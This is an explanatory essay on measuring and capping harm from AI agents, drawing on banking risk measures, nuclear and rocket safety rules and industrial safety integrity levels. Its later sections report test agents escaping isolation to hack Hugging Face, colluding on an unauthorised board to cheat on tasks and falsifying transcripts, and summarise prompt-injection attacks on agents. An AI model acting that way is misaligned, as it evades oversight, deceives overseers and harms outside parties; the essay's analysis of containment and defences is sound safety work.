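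For example, one agent loses exactly $1 million every year, and another loses $2 million with a probability of 0.5% and otherwise nothing. Both have a 99% ES of $1 million. If the company tosses a coin to decide which agent to use, its 99% ES is $1.25 million. But any rule for scoring forecasts that made $1 million the best forecast for each agent would also make it the best forecast for the coin toss, because the expected penalty there is the average of the two agents' expected penalties. The rule would therefore favor a forecast $250,000 below the true ES.

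Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel got around this problem in 2016 by proving that sound scoring rules exist for VaR and ES together, so auditors can rank forecasters who report both numbers. The Basel rules use ES to determine banks' capital but still use VaR to check their models, by counting the days when losses exceed VaR.

### Testing agents on their worst episodes

A new AI agent has no price history, but researchers can sometimes generate a record by running it through the same task many times. Tetteh and Fleming did this with simulated robots that had to reach a goal without touching hazards, or to run without exceeding a speed limit. Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the robot was allowed 25 penalty points for violations per episode. They ran each trained robot for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest penalty totals, which gives a 90% ES.

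The first tests covered five standard training methods that try to keep the average cost within the budget. On three navigation tasks, the robots' ES was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these robots also broke the limit on average cost, so checking the average would have caught them. But one method had an average cost of 19 points, safely within the budget, and an ES of 139.

Measuring ES exposed a danger that the average had hidden, but training against the tail had mixed results. Tetteh and Fleming used a method that penalised the predicted ES. It kept the tail within the budget in every training run on three of four movement tasks, but on none of four navigation tasks. When they tried several kinds of stronger penalty on one navigation task, the robots almost stopped making progress and their ES stayed above about 130. On two of the movement tasks, a version that penalised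 average cost also kept the tail within the budget, so training on ES was not always necessary.

The test also has a short reach, because 100 episodes will usually contain no failure of a kind that happens once in a thousand.

Researchers are applying tail measures to language models too. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to maximise the average score of its worst responses instead of all its responses. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, apply a tail limit while an agent is working. Before each step, their system samples several possible outputs, scores the danger of each, and averages the worst scores, giving the most weight to the highest. If the result exceeds what remains of a budget for the whole task, the system rejects the step and tries another.

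Pan and colleagues tested the system against attackers who insert malicious instructions into the user's prompt. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the underlying model, 48.4% of attacks succeeded when the system used the tail measure, compared with 77.75% when it used an overall average. The agent also completed slightly more ordinary tasks with the tail measure (94.75% compared with 91.75%), so the extra safety did not come from refusing more work.

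The comparison may overstate the advantage of the tail measure, because an overall average is lower than an average of the worst cases, so the same budget is a looser limit when the system applies it to the average. The version with the average did worse than an agent with no defence, against which 69.8% of attacks succeeded. The scores are also ratings from fixed rules and a language model, not recorded losses. The experiment supports using tail measures to choose safer actions, but it doesn't show how much harm the agent could cause in a year.

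### What an agent's loss distribution lacks

Calculating a yearly ES in dollars requires a loss distribution for the agent in real use. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model agents in financial markets, notes that VaR and ES assume a stable distribution and known correlations. An AI agent can violate both assumptions. A new model or permission may suddenly change its losses, and Srivastava points out that the rate of attempted misuse changes in response to the system and its safeguards. A few months without large losses from a purchasing agent may be as poor a guide to future losses as the steady prices of structured credit were before 2008.

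Without good data, ES depends even more than the expected loss on the probability we know least about. If the chance of the $1 billion loss rises from one in 10,000 to 30 in 10,000, the agent's expected loss grows about 11-fold, but its 99% ES grows about 20-fold, from $15 million to $303.5 million. This increase takes the ES from well under a $100 million limit to well over it.

ES does allow for bad estimates in one respect. Artzner and colleagues showed that any coherent risk measure can be calculated as the highest expected loss across a set of scenarios. For 99% ES, the scenarios are all the ways to reweight the loss distribution without making any outcome more than 100 times as likely as stated. For the purchasing agent, the worst reweighting raises the chance of the $1 billion loss from 0.1% to 10% and gives the $5 million loss the other 90%, so the expected loss is again $104.5 million.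 But ES still excludes any disaster that the assessors left out of the distribution, because its stated probability is zero and stays zero when multiplied by 100.

In banking, expected shortfall (ES) determines how much capital a bank must hold, so a bank with a higher ES may keep trading if it can raise the capital. The same approach works for overpayments by a purchasing agent, but when the harm is irreversible, such as a leaked database, a high ES is a reason to restrict the agent.

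### Stress scenarios in place of invented tails

Srivastava's R-BED procedure permits value at risk (VaR) or expected shortfall (ES) only where a defensible loss distribution exists. Without one, assessors must not invent a tail figure. Instead, they describe a severe but plausible event, which doesn't need a probability, list their assumptions, and ask whether the system and the organisation could withstand the loss. The scenarios must cover the failure of a component that several systems share, and losses that occur together.

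R-BED requires at least one scenario for every severe or irreversible harm, and for any system with authority to act at scale. If assessors omit the scenario, the claim that the organisation could cope stays unresolved. If that claim concerns a severe or irreversible harm, the company may not give the system full approval until the claim is resolved, however low the system's expected loss.

Assessors can also give bounds when they don't know how failures are related. Suppose the purchasing agent's payment ceiling fails in 10% of dangerous cases and its human approver in 20%. If the two fail independently, both fail in 2% of cases. If nobody has tested that assumption, R-BED uses the full possible range, from zero to 10%. The company has to plan for 10%, five times the independent estimate, until tests of both safeguards together justify a lower figure.

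Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether R-BED improves decisions. R-BED also depends on the loss distribution being "defensible", and a vendor that wants approval has a reason to defend one that makes the risk look low, as JPMorgan's traders had a reason to welcome a model that did the same. The Basel Committee faced this problem and gave banks specific tests, such as comparing predicted with actual losses each day. If a trading desk fails them, the bank must use the standard formula for that desk. R-BED has no equivalent test for a loss distribution.

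For the purchasing agent, the rule would probably divide the losses at the same point as a limit on expected loss would. Records could be enough to estimate ES for overpayments of up to $5 million, as long as the agents' tools and permissions stayed much the same. The $1 billion loss would need a scenario, such as a forged message that tricks the agent into paying thousands of false invoices before anyone notices. A company with $50 million in reserve could not withstand that loss, however unlikely it was.

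## Can the limit be the worst credible accident?

In the 1950s, US nuclear regulators, like anyone assessing a new AI agent, had almost no accidents to learn from, so they could not estimate a loss distribution for a reactor. Instead they chose one severe scenario, the worst accident worth planning for, and asked whether its harm would be tolerable. A plant that can withstand that accident should also withstand milder ones, so this method needs only one estimate of harm and, on its face, no probabilities.

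A limit of this kind for the purchasing agent might read, "In the worst credible accident, the agent causes losses of at most $5 million." The $1 billion loss breaks this limit only if it is credible.

### The accident that reactors had to withstand

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated the damage from a major reactor accident for Congress, which was preparing a law on compensation for such accidents. The study, known as WASH-740 (described in Wellock 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*), assumed that a reactor suddenly lost its cooling water, and that the emergency cooling and the containment building (the sealed outer shell) then both failed. It found that this could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. After polling experts, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody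 would ever know the exact figure.

The AEC's rule for choosing reactor sites used a milder accident. *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962) defines the "maximum credible accident" as one at least as hazardous as any other credible accident in the plant's lifetime. For a water-cooled reactor, this was usually a complete break in a major pipe, after which the coolant would escape, the fuel would melt and radioactive material would spread through the reactor building.

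The rule then limited the harm to people outside. Someone who stood at the edge of the plant's exclusion area for the first two hours could receive a dose of at most 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid. The same limits applied to someone further out, at the edge of a thinly populated zone, who stayed until the whole radioactive cloud had passed. To calculate how far away these edges had to be, DiNunno and colleagues assumed that all the radioactive noble gases, half the iodine and 1% of the solids escaped into the building, which then leaked 0.1% of its contents a day.

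Several of these assumptions were deliberately pessimistic. The calculation left out sprays and filters, which could have reduced the iodine by a further factor of 10 to 1,000. But although the containment building had also failed in WASH-740, the calculation assumed that it stayed intact, as the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), notes.

DiNunno and colleagues acknowledged that worse accidents were conceivable, although highly improbable. The AEC therefore added a separate requirement to keep reactors away from large towns. DiNunno and colleagues also warned that 25 rem was not an acceptable dose for the public. It was a reference value for judging sites and made sense only for reactors that were already very unlikely to have a major accident. The limit therefore still depended on a low probability of a major accident, but the AEC hadn't said how low.

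### How unlikely is "incredible"?

In 1966 experts reviewing two large reactors realised that a melting core might burn through its vessel and breach the containment building, which was meant to contain such an accident. An AEC task force endorsed the industry's proposal to make emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown would no longer be credible. An industry body argued against research into extreme accidents, saying that a major meltdown "would not be permitted to occur".

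Experts could disagree enormously about which accidents were credible. In 1969 an adviser to the AEC warned that a reactor might fail to shut down after a routine disturbance, such as a loss of feedwater. All four US reactor vendors replied that this was not credible, and General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. According to Wellock, experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the odds between one in 100 and one in 10,000. The lowest of these estimates was 40 billion times General Electric's.

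The dispute led AEC staff to state, for the first time, an informal goal of a one-in-a-million probability for a major accident and one in 10 million for any single scenario. Wellock adds that nobody could verify such numbers without generations of operating experience.

In 1967, F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, objected that it was arbitrary to regulate plants by design-basis accidents, the chosen accidents that a plant must be able to withstand. Calling an accident "credible" means placing its probability above some cut-off, even if nobody has stated one. An accident just above the cut-off can then determine the whole design, while a far worse one just below it is ignored.

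Farmer proposed judging a whole range of accidents, each with a probability and consequences. He measured severity by the amount of radioactive iodine released, and drew a curve showing the highest acceptable frequency for each size of release. Griesmeyer and Okrent's *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* gives the curve's slope as −1.5 on logarithmic scales, so a release ten times larger had to be about 32 times rarer (10^1.5).

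A company could draw a similar curve for its purchasing agent. If it accepts a 2% yearly chance of a $5 million loss, the same slope gives:

highest acceptable probability = 2% × ($5 million ÷ loss)^1.5

A $50 million loss could then have a yearly probability of about 1 in 1,600, and a $1 billion loss about 1 in 140,000. The agent's actual probability of a $1 billion loss, 1 in 1,000, is about 140 times too high.

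The curve shows the cut-off and lets it vary with the size of the loss. But a vendor could evade the cut-off by splitting one scenario into many. If ten kinds of forged invoice could each cause the $1 billion loss, the frequency of each might fall below the curve while their combined frequency was well above it. A Canadian proposal of 1978, which Griesmeyer and Okrent also describe, prevented this by limiting the total frequency of all accidents within each range of severity.

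### From one accident to many sequences

Farmer's method requires a probability for every serious accident. The AEC's attempts to estimate these probabilities in the mid-1960s had gone badly. One contractor concluded only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. The AEC published neither this estimate nor another that was so low that, even at its pessimistic end, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had only one accident.

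In 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to try again. The resulting *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) of 1975 employed nearly 60 experts and combined two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts from a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works back through the broken pumps, valves and power supplies that could cause it. An event tree starts from a trigger, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safeguard depending on whether it works. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that sequence of events.

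For the purchasing agent, one branch might begin with a skilful forgery, which reaches the agent in half of all years and fools it 10% of the time. As before, the payment ceiling fails 10% of the time and the human approver 20%. If these failures are independent, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in a thousand a year.

WASH-1400 changed which accidents the experts worried about. Its 1974 draft put the overall probability of an accident at one in 17,000, about 60 times higher than the one in a million that regulators had long assumed. The biggest contributors were small leaks, human error and faults that disabled several systems at once, not the large pipe break that had shaped the siting rule.

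The study also had serious flaws, including incomplete data, faulty calculations and misleading comparisons with well-measured risks such as plane crashes. The NRC partly rejected it in 1979. That March, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water slowly drained from the reactor. Operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted. A small leak and human error had caused the accident, as WASH-1400 had suggested they might. The containment building, designed for the large accident, held and limited the harm from this one.

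In 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The plant's original design allowed for a tsunami of about 3 metres, and its operator had later raised the figure to about 6 metres. The water flooded the backup power supplies of several reactors at once, and three cores melted. A list of accident sequences and their probabilities would have helped only if it had included a wave of that size and given it a realistic probability. Before Rasmussen's study began, Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who recruited him, doubted that such methods could ensure analysts had considered every way a reactor might fail.

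### Rocket launches and the "maximum probable loss"

US rules for commercial rocket launches use the idea of a worst accident but state how probable a loss must be to count. *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* (14 CFR Part 440) defines the "maximum probable loss" as the greatest dollar loss reasonably expected from injuries or property damage. A loss is "reasonably expected" if its probability is at least one in 10 million for harm to the public, or at least one in 100,000 for harm to government property and staff.

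The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates this loss for each licence and uses it to decide how much insurance the launch company must buy. As of August 2026, the requirement can't exceed $500 million for claims by the public or $100 million for government property, and is lower if the market doesn't offer that much cover at a reasonable price. According to an FAA (2021) report to Congress, the agency used to estimate the casualties from falling debris, multiply them by 1.5 in the launch area to allow for fires and collapsing buildings, and value each casualty at $3 million. Ten debris casualties in the launch area would therefore count as 15, valued at $45 million.

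Once its cut-off is stated, the worst credible accident is very similar to a value at risk (VaR), here at the 99.99999% level for each launch. Like VaR, it has the weakness of ignoring how large any rarer loss would be. But stating the cut-off lets assessors see where they disagree.

Like any cap on compensation, the maximum probable loss doesn't limit the damage itself.

### Limiting what the agent can do

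Engineers can model where a rocket's debris will fall, but nobody can yet predict an AI agent's behaviour well enough to defend a figure like one in 10 million. The agent's owner can instead limit the worst case by restricting what the agent can do.

Suppose the purchasing agent can pay only from a bank account that holds $200,000, and only a human can add money. The agent cannot pay out more than $200,000 between top-ups, even if a bug, a fraudster or a goal of its own leads it to overspend. Narrow permissions work similarly for data. If the agent can read the records of only 50 suppliers, it can leak only those records. Isolation goes further by cutting the agent off from all outside systems.

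Making actions reversible limits the loss to the harm done before someone intervenes. If the agent can pay out $50,000 a day and staff check the payments once a month, it could lose about $1.5 million before anyone notices. Checking every two days would cut that to $100,000. If the bank also held each payment for three days, staff could cancel a bad one before any money left.

The limit has to apply to total harm. An agent that may spend up to $10,000 per order could still lose $10 million by placing 1,000 bad orders in an afternoon. The earlier $1 billion scenario, in which a forged message leads to thousands of false invoices, depends on the lack of a limit on the total.

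Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), most of them at the AI search company Perplexity, built and tested a system that keeps such totals while an agent works. The system, described in *RATION*, uses an idea from a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government: measure the risk of each action, add up the risks, and restrict access when the total passes a threshold.

Before each task, a language model reads the user's request and turns it into explicit limits, such as a permitted email recipient, a maximum of $200 per transfer or a maximum of three emails. It also matches the task to a category of similar past tasks. The system takes a list of permitted tools and three thresholds from those past tasks. The thresholds apply to the total number of actions, the number of actions that change data or contact outsiders, and the amount of text the model processes. Each threshold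 is normally the level that 95% of past tasks did not exceed.

Ordinary software, not a language model, then checks every action before it happens. It blocks any action that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool that isn't on the list. If an action would cross one of the three thresholds, the software pauses it and asks the agent to reconsider.

Du and colleagues tested RATION mainly against malicious instructions hidden in the web pages, files and other material that an agent reads. On the hardest of four test sets, which covers 14 kinds of work, RATION cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5%. With RATION, the agent completed 69.1% of its tasks while under attack, compared with 65.7% without it. A rival defence that only removed tools cut successful attacks further, to 11.2%, but the agent then completed 27.3% of its tasks.

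On the other three sets, attacks succeeded at most 1.4% of the time. Du and colleagues added the controls one at a time for one of these sets, AgentDyn.

| Controls in use | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Explicit limits on single actions | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| Explicit limits on totals as well | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| List of permitted tools as well | 5.9% | 63.6% |
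| Thresholds from past tasks as well | 1.4% | 57.3% |

Limits on totals more than halved the number of attacks that got past the limits on single actions. The thresholds from past tasks helped here, but in a similar experiment on telecom work they stopped no further attacks.

RATION also helped when there was no attacker. In one test, a web page the user had asked for was missing. Agents responded unsafely, for example by looking in places the user hadn't authorised, in 83.3% of runs without a defence and in no runs with RATION.

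These results show that counting actions can make harm rarer, but the thresholds set from past tasks don't cap it. The system raises the threshold by half after each pause to avoid repeatedly interrupting useful work, so a threshold of 20 changes to data would rise to about 150 after five pauses. The explicit limits and the list of permitted tools are firm, but the list doesn't restrict how often the agent uses a permitted tool, and a language model has to extract the explicit limits correctly from the request. These limits also apply to one task at a time, so an agent with a $200 limit per task could still lose $200,000 over 1,000 tasks.

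Attackers who adapted their methods to RATION raised their success rate on telecom tasks from 6.4% to as much as 15.7% by tampering with material that the system treated as trustworthy. Protecting that material brought the rate down to 1.2%.

### Harm that the cap doesn't count

One of the successful attacks made an agent tell a customer that a bill of $75.89 came to $80. The agent had looked up the right bill using a permitted tool, and RATION doesn't check whether the agent's final answer is true. A spending cap would not have helped either, because the agent spent nothing.

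A spending cap fails to limit much of the harm to other people in this way. The purchasing agent could stay well within its $200,000 cap and still buy $2,000 worth of weak bolts that later injure a worker. It could also email every supplier false instructions about where to send refunds. The cap limits what the company can pay out, which may have little to do with what others lose when they rely on the agent's purchases or believe its messages.

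Leaks are also hard to cap once the agent has the information. A single email can carry a whole database, so limiting the number of emails does little, and nobody can recall the copies. The firm limit is on what the agent can read. This makes the agent less useful, because one that sees only 50 suppliers can't compare prices across 5,000. The company could keep much of the benefit by letting the agent see all the prices but none of the bank details.

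### When isolation fails

All these limits assume that the barrier holds, as the AEC's siting rule assumed the containment building would. That assumption failed badly for AI agents in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

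Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

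The details are uncertain because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI tools to read over a thousand very long transcripts, but the main point doesn't depend on the exact counts. The agents had found a gap in a service they all shared, which nobody had designed to keep its users apart. Before the test, an assessor who trusted the isolation could have argued that the worst credible accident was a spoiled experiment.

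Human oversight also failed to limit the damage. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts. A limit based on how quickly people notice a problem is therefore weak if the agent can alter the records they check.

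The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents had also escaped test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee agents will stay inside their test environments.

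A company can still use barriers to limit harm, but it has to allow for their failure. Under the Canadian proposal of 1978, a reactor's designers could not claim that a special safety system, such as the automatic shutdown, would be unavailable less than one time in a thousand, even if their own estimate was lower. When General Electric wanted weaker containment rules in return for more reliable cooling, Clifford Beck, an AEC adviser, argued for lines of defence "which differ in nature and in objective". For the purchasing agent, a balance that the bank enforces is a better second barrier than another instruction in the agent's prompt, because a forgery that misleads the agent has no effect on the bank's software.

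Suppose the bank's limit fails one time in a thousand. If one forgery a year reaches the agent, the yearly chance of losing more than the balance this way is at most one in a thousand, even if the agent acts on every forgery. The company can therefore state this limit without knowing how often its agent acts on forgeries.

But the calculation assumes that the barrier faces one challenge a year. An agent searching for a way through may challenge it thousands of times and can learn from each failure. Even without learning, if 700 agents each tried such a barrier once, independently, the probability that at least one got through would be about 50%.

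## Do safety integrity levels fit AI agents?

Industrial engineers often specify how often a barrier may fail, such as one time in a thousand. Their field, functional safety, deals with equipment that has to act to prevent an accident. Suppose a chemical plant pumps gas into a vessel that may burst at 12 bar. A sensor measures the pressure, and if it reaches 10 bar, a computer closes a valve on the inlet pipe. The sensor, computer and valve together perform one safety function, closing the inlet at 10 bar.

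The general standard for such functions is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its current edition, IEC (2010), has four bands of permitted failure rates, called safety integrity levels (SILs). If a function has to act at most once a year, the band limits its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it has to act. If it has to act more often or continuously, the band limits its dangerous failures per hour.

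| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10^−6 to 10^−5 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10^−7 to 10^−6 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10^−8 to 10^−7 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10^−9 to 10^−8 |

Each band includes its lower figure but not its upper one. A rate of 10^−6 per hour is one failure in a million hours, or about 114 years.

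To choose a level, engineers compare how often the accident would happen without the safety function with how often the company will accept it. Suppose the vessel would burst once in 10 years without the valve, and the company accepts one burst in 10,000 years:

highest acceptable probability of failure on demand = (1 ÷ 10,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 10) = 0.001

The function has to make a burst 1,000 times rarer, which is on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. A careful engineer would specify SIL 3, because the once-in-10-years figure is an estimate. If the pressure actually rose too high every five years, the function could fail no more than once in every 2,000 times it was needed.

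### Failures with a rate and failures without one

Engineers can calculate a failure probability for hardware because parts wear out at rates that manufacturers can measure. Suppose the valve jams open once in a million hours on average, and staff test it once a year (every 8,760 hours). A jam then stays hidden for half a year on average:

probability of failure on demand ≈ ½ × 10^−6 × 8,760 ≈ 0.0044

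This is within SIL 2. Monthly tests would cut it to about 0.0004, which is within SIL 3, although the sensor and computer would add some failures.

The company could also install a second valve. With yearly tests, the chance of finding both jammed is about 1 in 39,000 if the valves jam independently. But if 5% of jams have a cause that blocks both valves, such as dirt in the gas, the chance rises to about 1 in 4,100.

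Now suppose a programmer typed 100 bar instead of 10. No part has broken, but the function will fail every time, in every plant that uses the software. Engineers call this a systematic failure. The standard defines it as a failure that follows deterministically from its cause and can be removed only by changing something like the design or the operating procedures. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) repeats this definition. Opening and closing the valve every month would not reveal the mistake.

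For systematic failures, IEC 61508 prescribes methods instead of measuring a failure rate. It lists techniques for specifying, writing and testing software, and how strongly it recommends each one depends on the SIL. For example, it makes no recommendation about mathematical specification and proof at SIL 1 but highly recommends them at SIL 4. A claim that the vessel's safety function meets SIL 3 therefore rests on a calculated failure rate for the hardware and a record that the programmers used suitable methods.

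However, following the methods doesn't show that the function meets the required failure probability. Suppose that one in a hundred projects that use SIL 3 methods still leaves a software fault that stops the valve from closing. Since nobody knows which project has the fault, each project's valve has a 1% chance of failing to close on demand because of software alone. That is about 27 times the hardware's figure with monthly tests, and high enough to put the whole function in SIL 1, even though the hardware calculation would be unchanged.

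Braband and Schäbe, of the rail company Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland respectively, give the usual reply from practitioners in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They explain that engineers treat ordinary software as deterministic and expect the standard's requirements to reduce its errors to an acceptable level. Measuring the failure rate instead is rarely practical, since demonstrating SIL 4 this way would require about 300 million hours of operation without a failure.

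This is a good reason to use the methods, but it doesn't supply the missing number. Engineers trust the methods because they have long experience of how conventional software goes wrong. ISO/IEC describe a robust body of knowledge about avoiding systematic failures in such software, but say the list of measures needs extending for AI. The practitioners' reply is therefore weaker for AI, even if it is right about valves.

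### AI in the current standard and the next one

The 2010 edition of the standard lists "Artificial intelligence / fault correction" as a technique that is not recommended for SIL 2 to SIL 4. A developer can still use it if they justify it and the safety assessor agrees. People often read this entry too broadly, as advice against any use of AI above SIL 1. One example is *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices.

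According to another part of the standard, the entry covers AI that helps predict or correct faults, or that supports maintenance and supervision. Braband and Schäbe read this as AI that changes a control system in response to the system's own faults. On this reading, the entry wouldn't apply to an AI that decides when to close the vessel's inlet, because that AI would be doing the control system's main job.

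The narrower reading doesn't make approval much easier, because the rest of the standard still applies. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) notes that the standard's techniques cannot handle "black box" software, whose workings nobody can analyse, and that statistical evaluation of safety software is controversial. *Locks for the use of IEC 61508 to ML Safety-Critical Applications* also finds the standard unsuitable for complex machine learning. The paper suggests a new development process, a minimum level of transparency, and evidence that the AI is robust.

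A third edition is nearly ready. Voting closed on November 13, 2026, on the final text of Part 1, the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), but the document was still listed as in development. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page.

The new edition draws on the ISO/IEC report TR 5469 for its treatment of AI. TR 5469 divides AI technology into three classes. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards, such as a simple formula whose values an engineer set by hand. Existing standards are not enough for class II, but engineers can identify extra methods that cover what the standards lack. For class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. TR 5469 places deep learning models, which include language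 models, most likely in class II or III.

A 2025 draft of Part 1 from BSI, the British standards body, covers class I, and class II only in combination with further requirements from a planned series called TS 22440. For class III, the draft allows a SIL only for the hardware that runs the AI. A vendor could therefore run a language model on a computer suitable for SIL 3, but that rating would not cover the model's decisions. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels have a similar name but are not SILs, because they don't specify failure rates.

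TR 5469 is only guidance, as Ladkin points out, whereas TS 22440 is meant to contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a page on Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, these will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. The comment period on ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed on April 11, 2026. It appears that no part of the series has been published yet, so the third edition may arrive before the requirements it needs for class II.

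### Giving the AI a share of the failure budget

Braband and Schäbe propose treating an AI's errors as if they were random hardware failures. The AI's wrong decisions would then count toward the dangerous failures the SIL permits. The vessel's safety function is allowed to fail with a probability of 0.001. If the hardware accounts for 0.0004 of that, the AI's probability of missing a dangerous pressure can be at most 0.0006.

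They illustrate the idea with a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single number. The same mathematics works for an AI that judges from one noisy reading whether the vessel is in danger. Suppose readings from a vessel in danger follow a normal distribution with an average of 12 bar and a standard deviation of 0.5 bar, and the AI closes the valve at any reading above 10 bar. With Φ for the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the average:

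probability of missing the danger = Φ((10 − 12) ÷ 0.5) = Φ(−4) ≈ 0.00003

The AI easily stays within its share. But if the standard deviation is really 0.7 bar, the probability of a miss is about 0.002, more than three times the AI's share. Lowering the threshold to 9.5 bar would reduce that probability to about 0.0002 but cause more false alarms. If readings from a safe vessel average 8 bar with the same standard deviation, the AI would close the valve for 1.6% of them instead of 0.2%.

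The result depends on the spread of the readings, which someone has to estimate from data. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes the true distribution is known. In practice, an assessor would have to check that the mathematical model is correct, that the training data are representative, and that every copy of the system operates in a similar environment. These checks may be feasible for a pressure reading, but nobody has a comparable distribution for a language model that reads suppliers' emails. Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that more flexible models are harder to analyse.

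### A conventional safety function around the AI

Engineers can avoid much of this problem by keeping the AI out of the safety function. The AI could run the pump to produce as much as possible, while the original sensor, computer and valve still close the inlet at 10 bar. The company could then claim a SIL for that safety function without claiming one for the AI.

TR 5469 describes several designs of this kind. A monitor can switch to a conventional controller or cut the power when the AI behaves abnormally, or a supervisor can restrict the AI to a safe range of actions. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor for AI in cars, under the automotive standard ISO 26262. The paper argues that the monitor could detect the AI's failures and put the car into a safe state even if the AI gave no warning.

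The AI's behaviour still matters because it affects how often the safety function has to act. If the AI drives the pressure up to a dangerous level once a year instead of once in 10 years, a valve that fails one time in 1,000 would allow a burst every 1,000 years. To meet the original target of one in 10,000 years, the valve could fail at most one time in 10,000, which is on the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. But the company now has to estimate the frequency of an event that happens about once a year, which is much easier than for one that happens once in 10,000 years.

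This design requires a simple device that can recognise danger in time to prevent it. Pressure is easy to measure, but TR 5469 warns that simple limits can be so restrictive that the AI does little more than imitate the limiter. A human supervisor doesn't always help. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who doesn't notice black ice, can't see why the autonomous car is driving so cautiously, and takes control.

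### Why the purchasing agent fits badly

IEC 61508 ties each safety function to a specific hazardous event, such as the vessel bursting, but the purchasing agent can cause more kinds of harm than anyone can list in advance. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that data effectively serve as a machine-learning component's specification, which is always incomplete. Systems in open environments also meet new situations that they may not recognise as new. For example, a supplier might invent a discount fraud that appears in neither the agent's training data nor the company's list of hazards.

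It is also unclear what counts as a demand. For the vessel, a demand is a rise in pressure to 10 bar. For a filter that blocks forged invoices, it might be each forgery that arrives, in which case fraudsters decide how many demands there are. A filter that misses one forgery in 1,000 would fall within SIL 2 if forgeries were rare. But if 100,000 arrive each year, it lets through 100, or about 0.01 an hour, which is over 1,000 times the SIL 1 limit for frequent demands.

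Closing the inlet makes the vessel safe, but stopping an agent can do harm. A hospital might run out of oxygen if its agent stops ordering it. An agent stopped halfway through changing suppliers might have cancelled the old contract without signing the new one. The right response depends on what the agent was doing, so a simple device may not be able to choose it.

Hostile inputs are a harder problem because they undermine the idea of a failure rate. The third edition requires engineers to consider malicious actions when they analyse hazards, but the detailed security requirements are in other standards. TR 5469 notes that inputs chosen to mislead an AI model can make it give wrong answers without a software malfunction, and that existing standards for conventional systems do not protect sufficiently against such inputs. Inputs that make one model fail often make others fail too, so a second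 model may be a poor backup.

An AI that misses one forgery in 10,000 in tests may miss the same forgery every time. A fraudster who finds it can send it repeatedly, so the one-in-10,000 figure won't predict the losses. Current defences also fail far more often than the rates in the table allow. On the hardest test set for RATION, the system that limits an agent's actions, 16.5% of attacks succeeded, and a safety function that failed on that share of demands wouldn't qualify even for SIL 1.

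SILs fit the purchasing agent best where its owner can isolate one simple function, such as the bank refusing any payment that exceeds the balance. This function has a clear demand (a payment that is too large) and a clear safe response (refusal), and engineers can build and assess it as conventional software.

But a SIL for that refusal limits only how often the refusal fails, not how much is lost when it does. It also doesn't cover harms that a spending cap misses, such as leaks. The standard defines harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment, so a leak of suppliers' bank details may not count.

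Even with a complete set of safety functions, the total risk would be higher than the risk of any one kind of accident. If the company identified 20 kinds of accident and limited each to once in 10,000 years, it should expect one of them about every 500 years, plus any accidents it had not thought to list.

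## How much harm is acceptable, and who decides?

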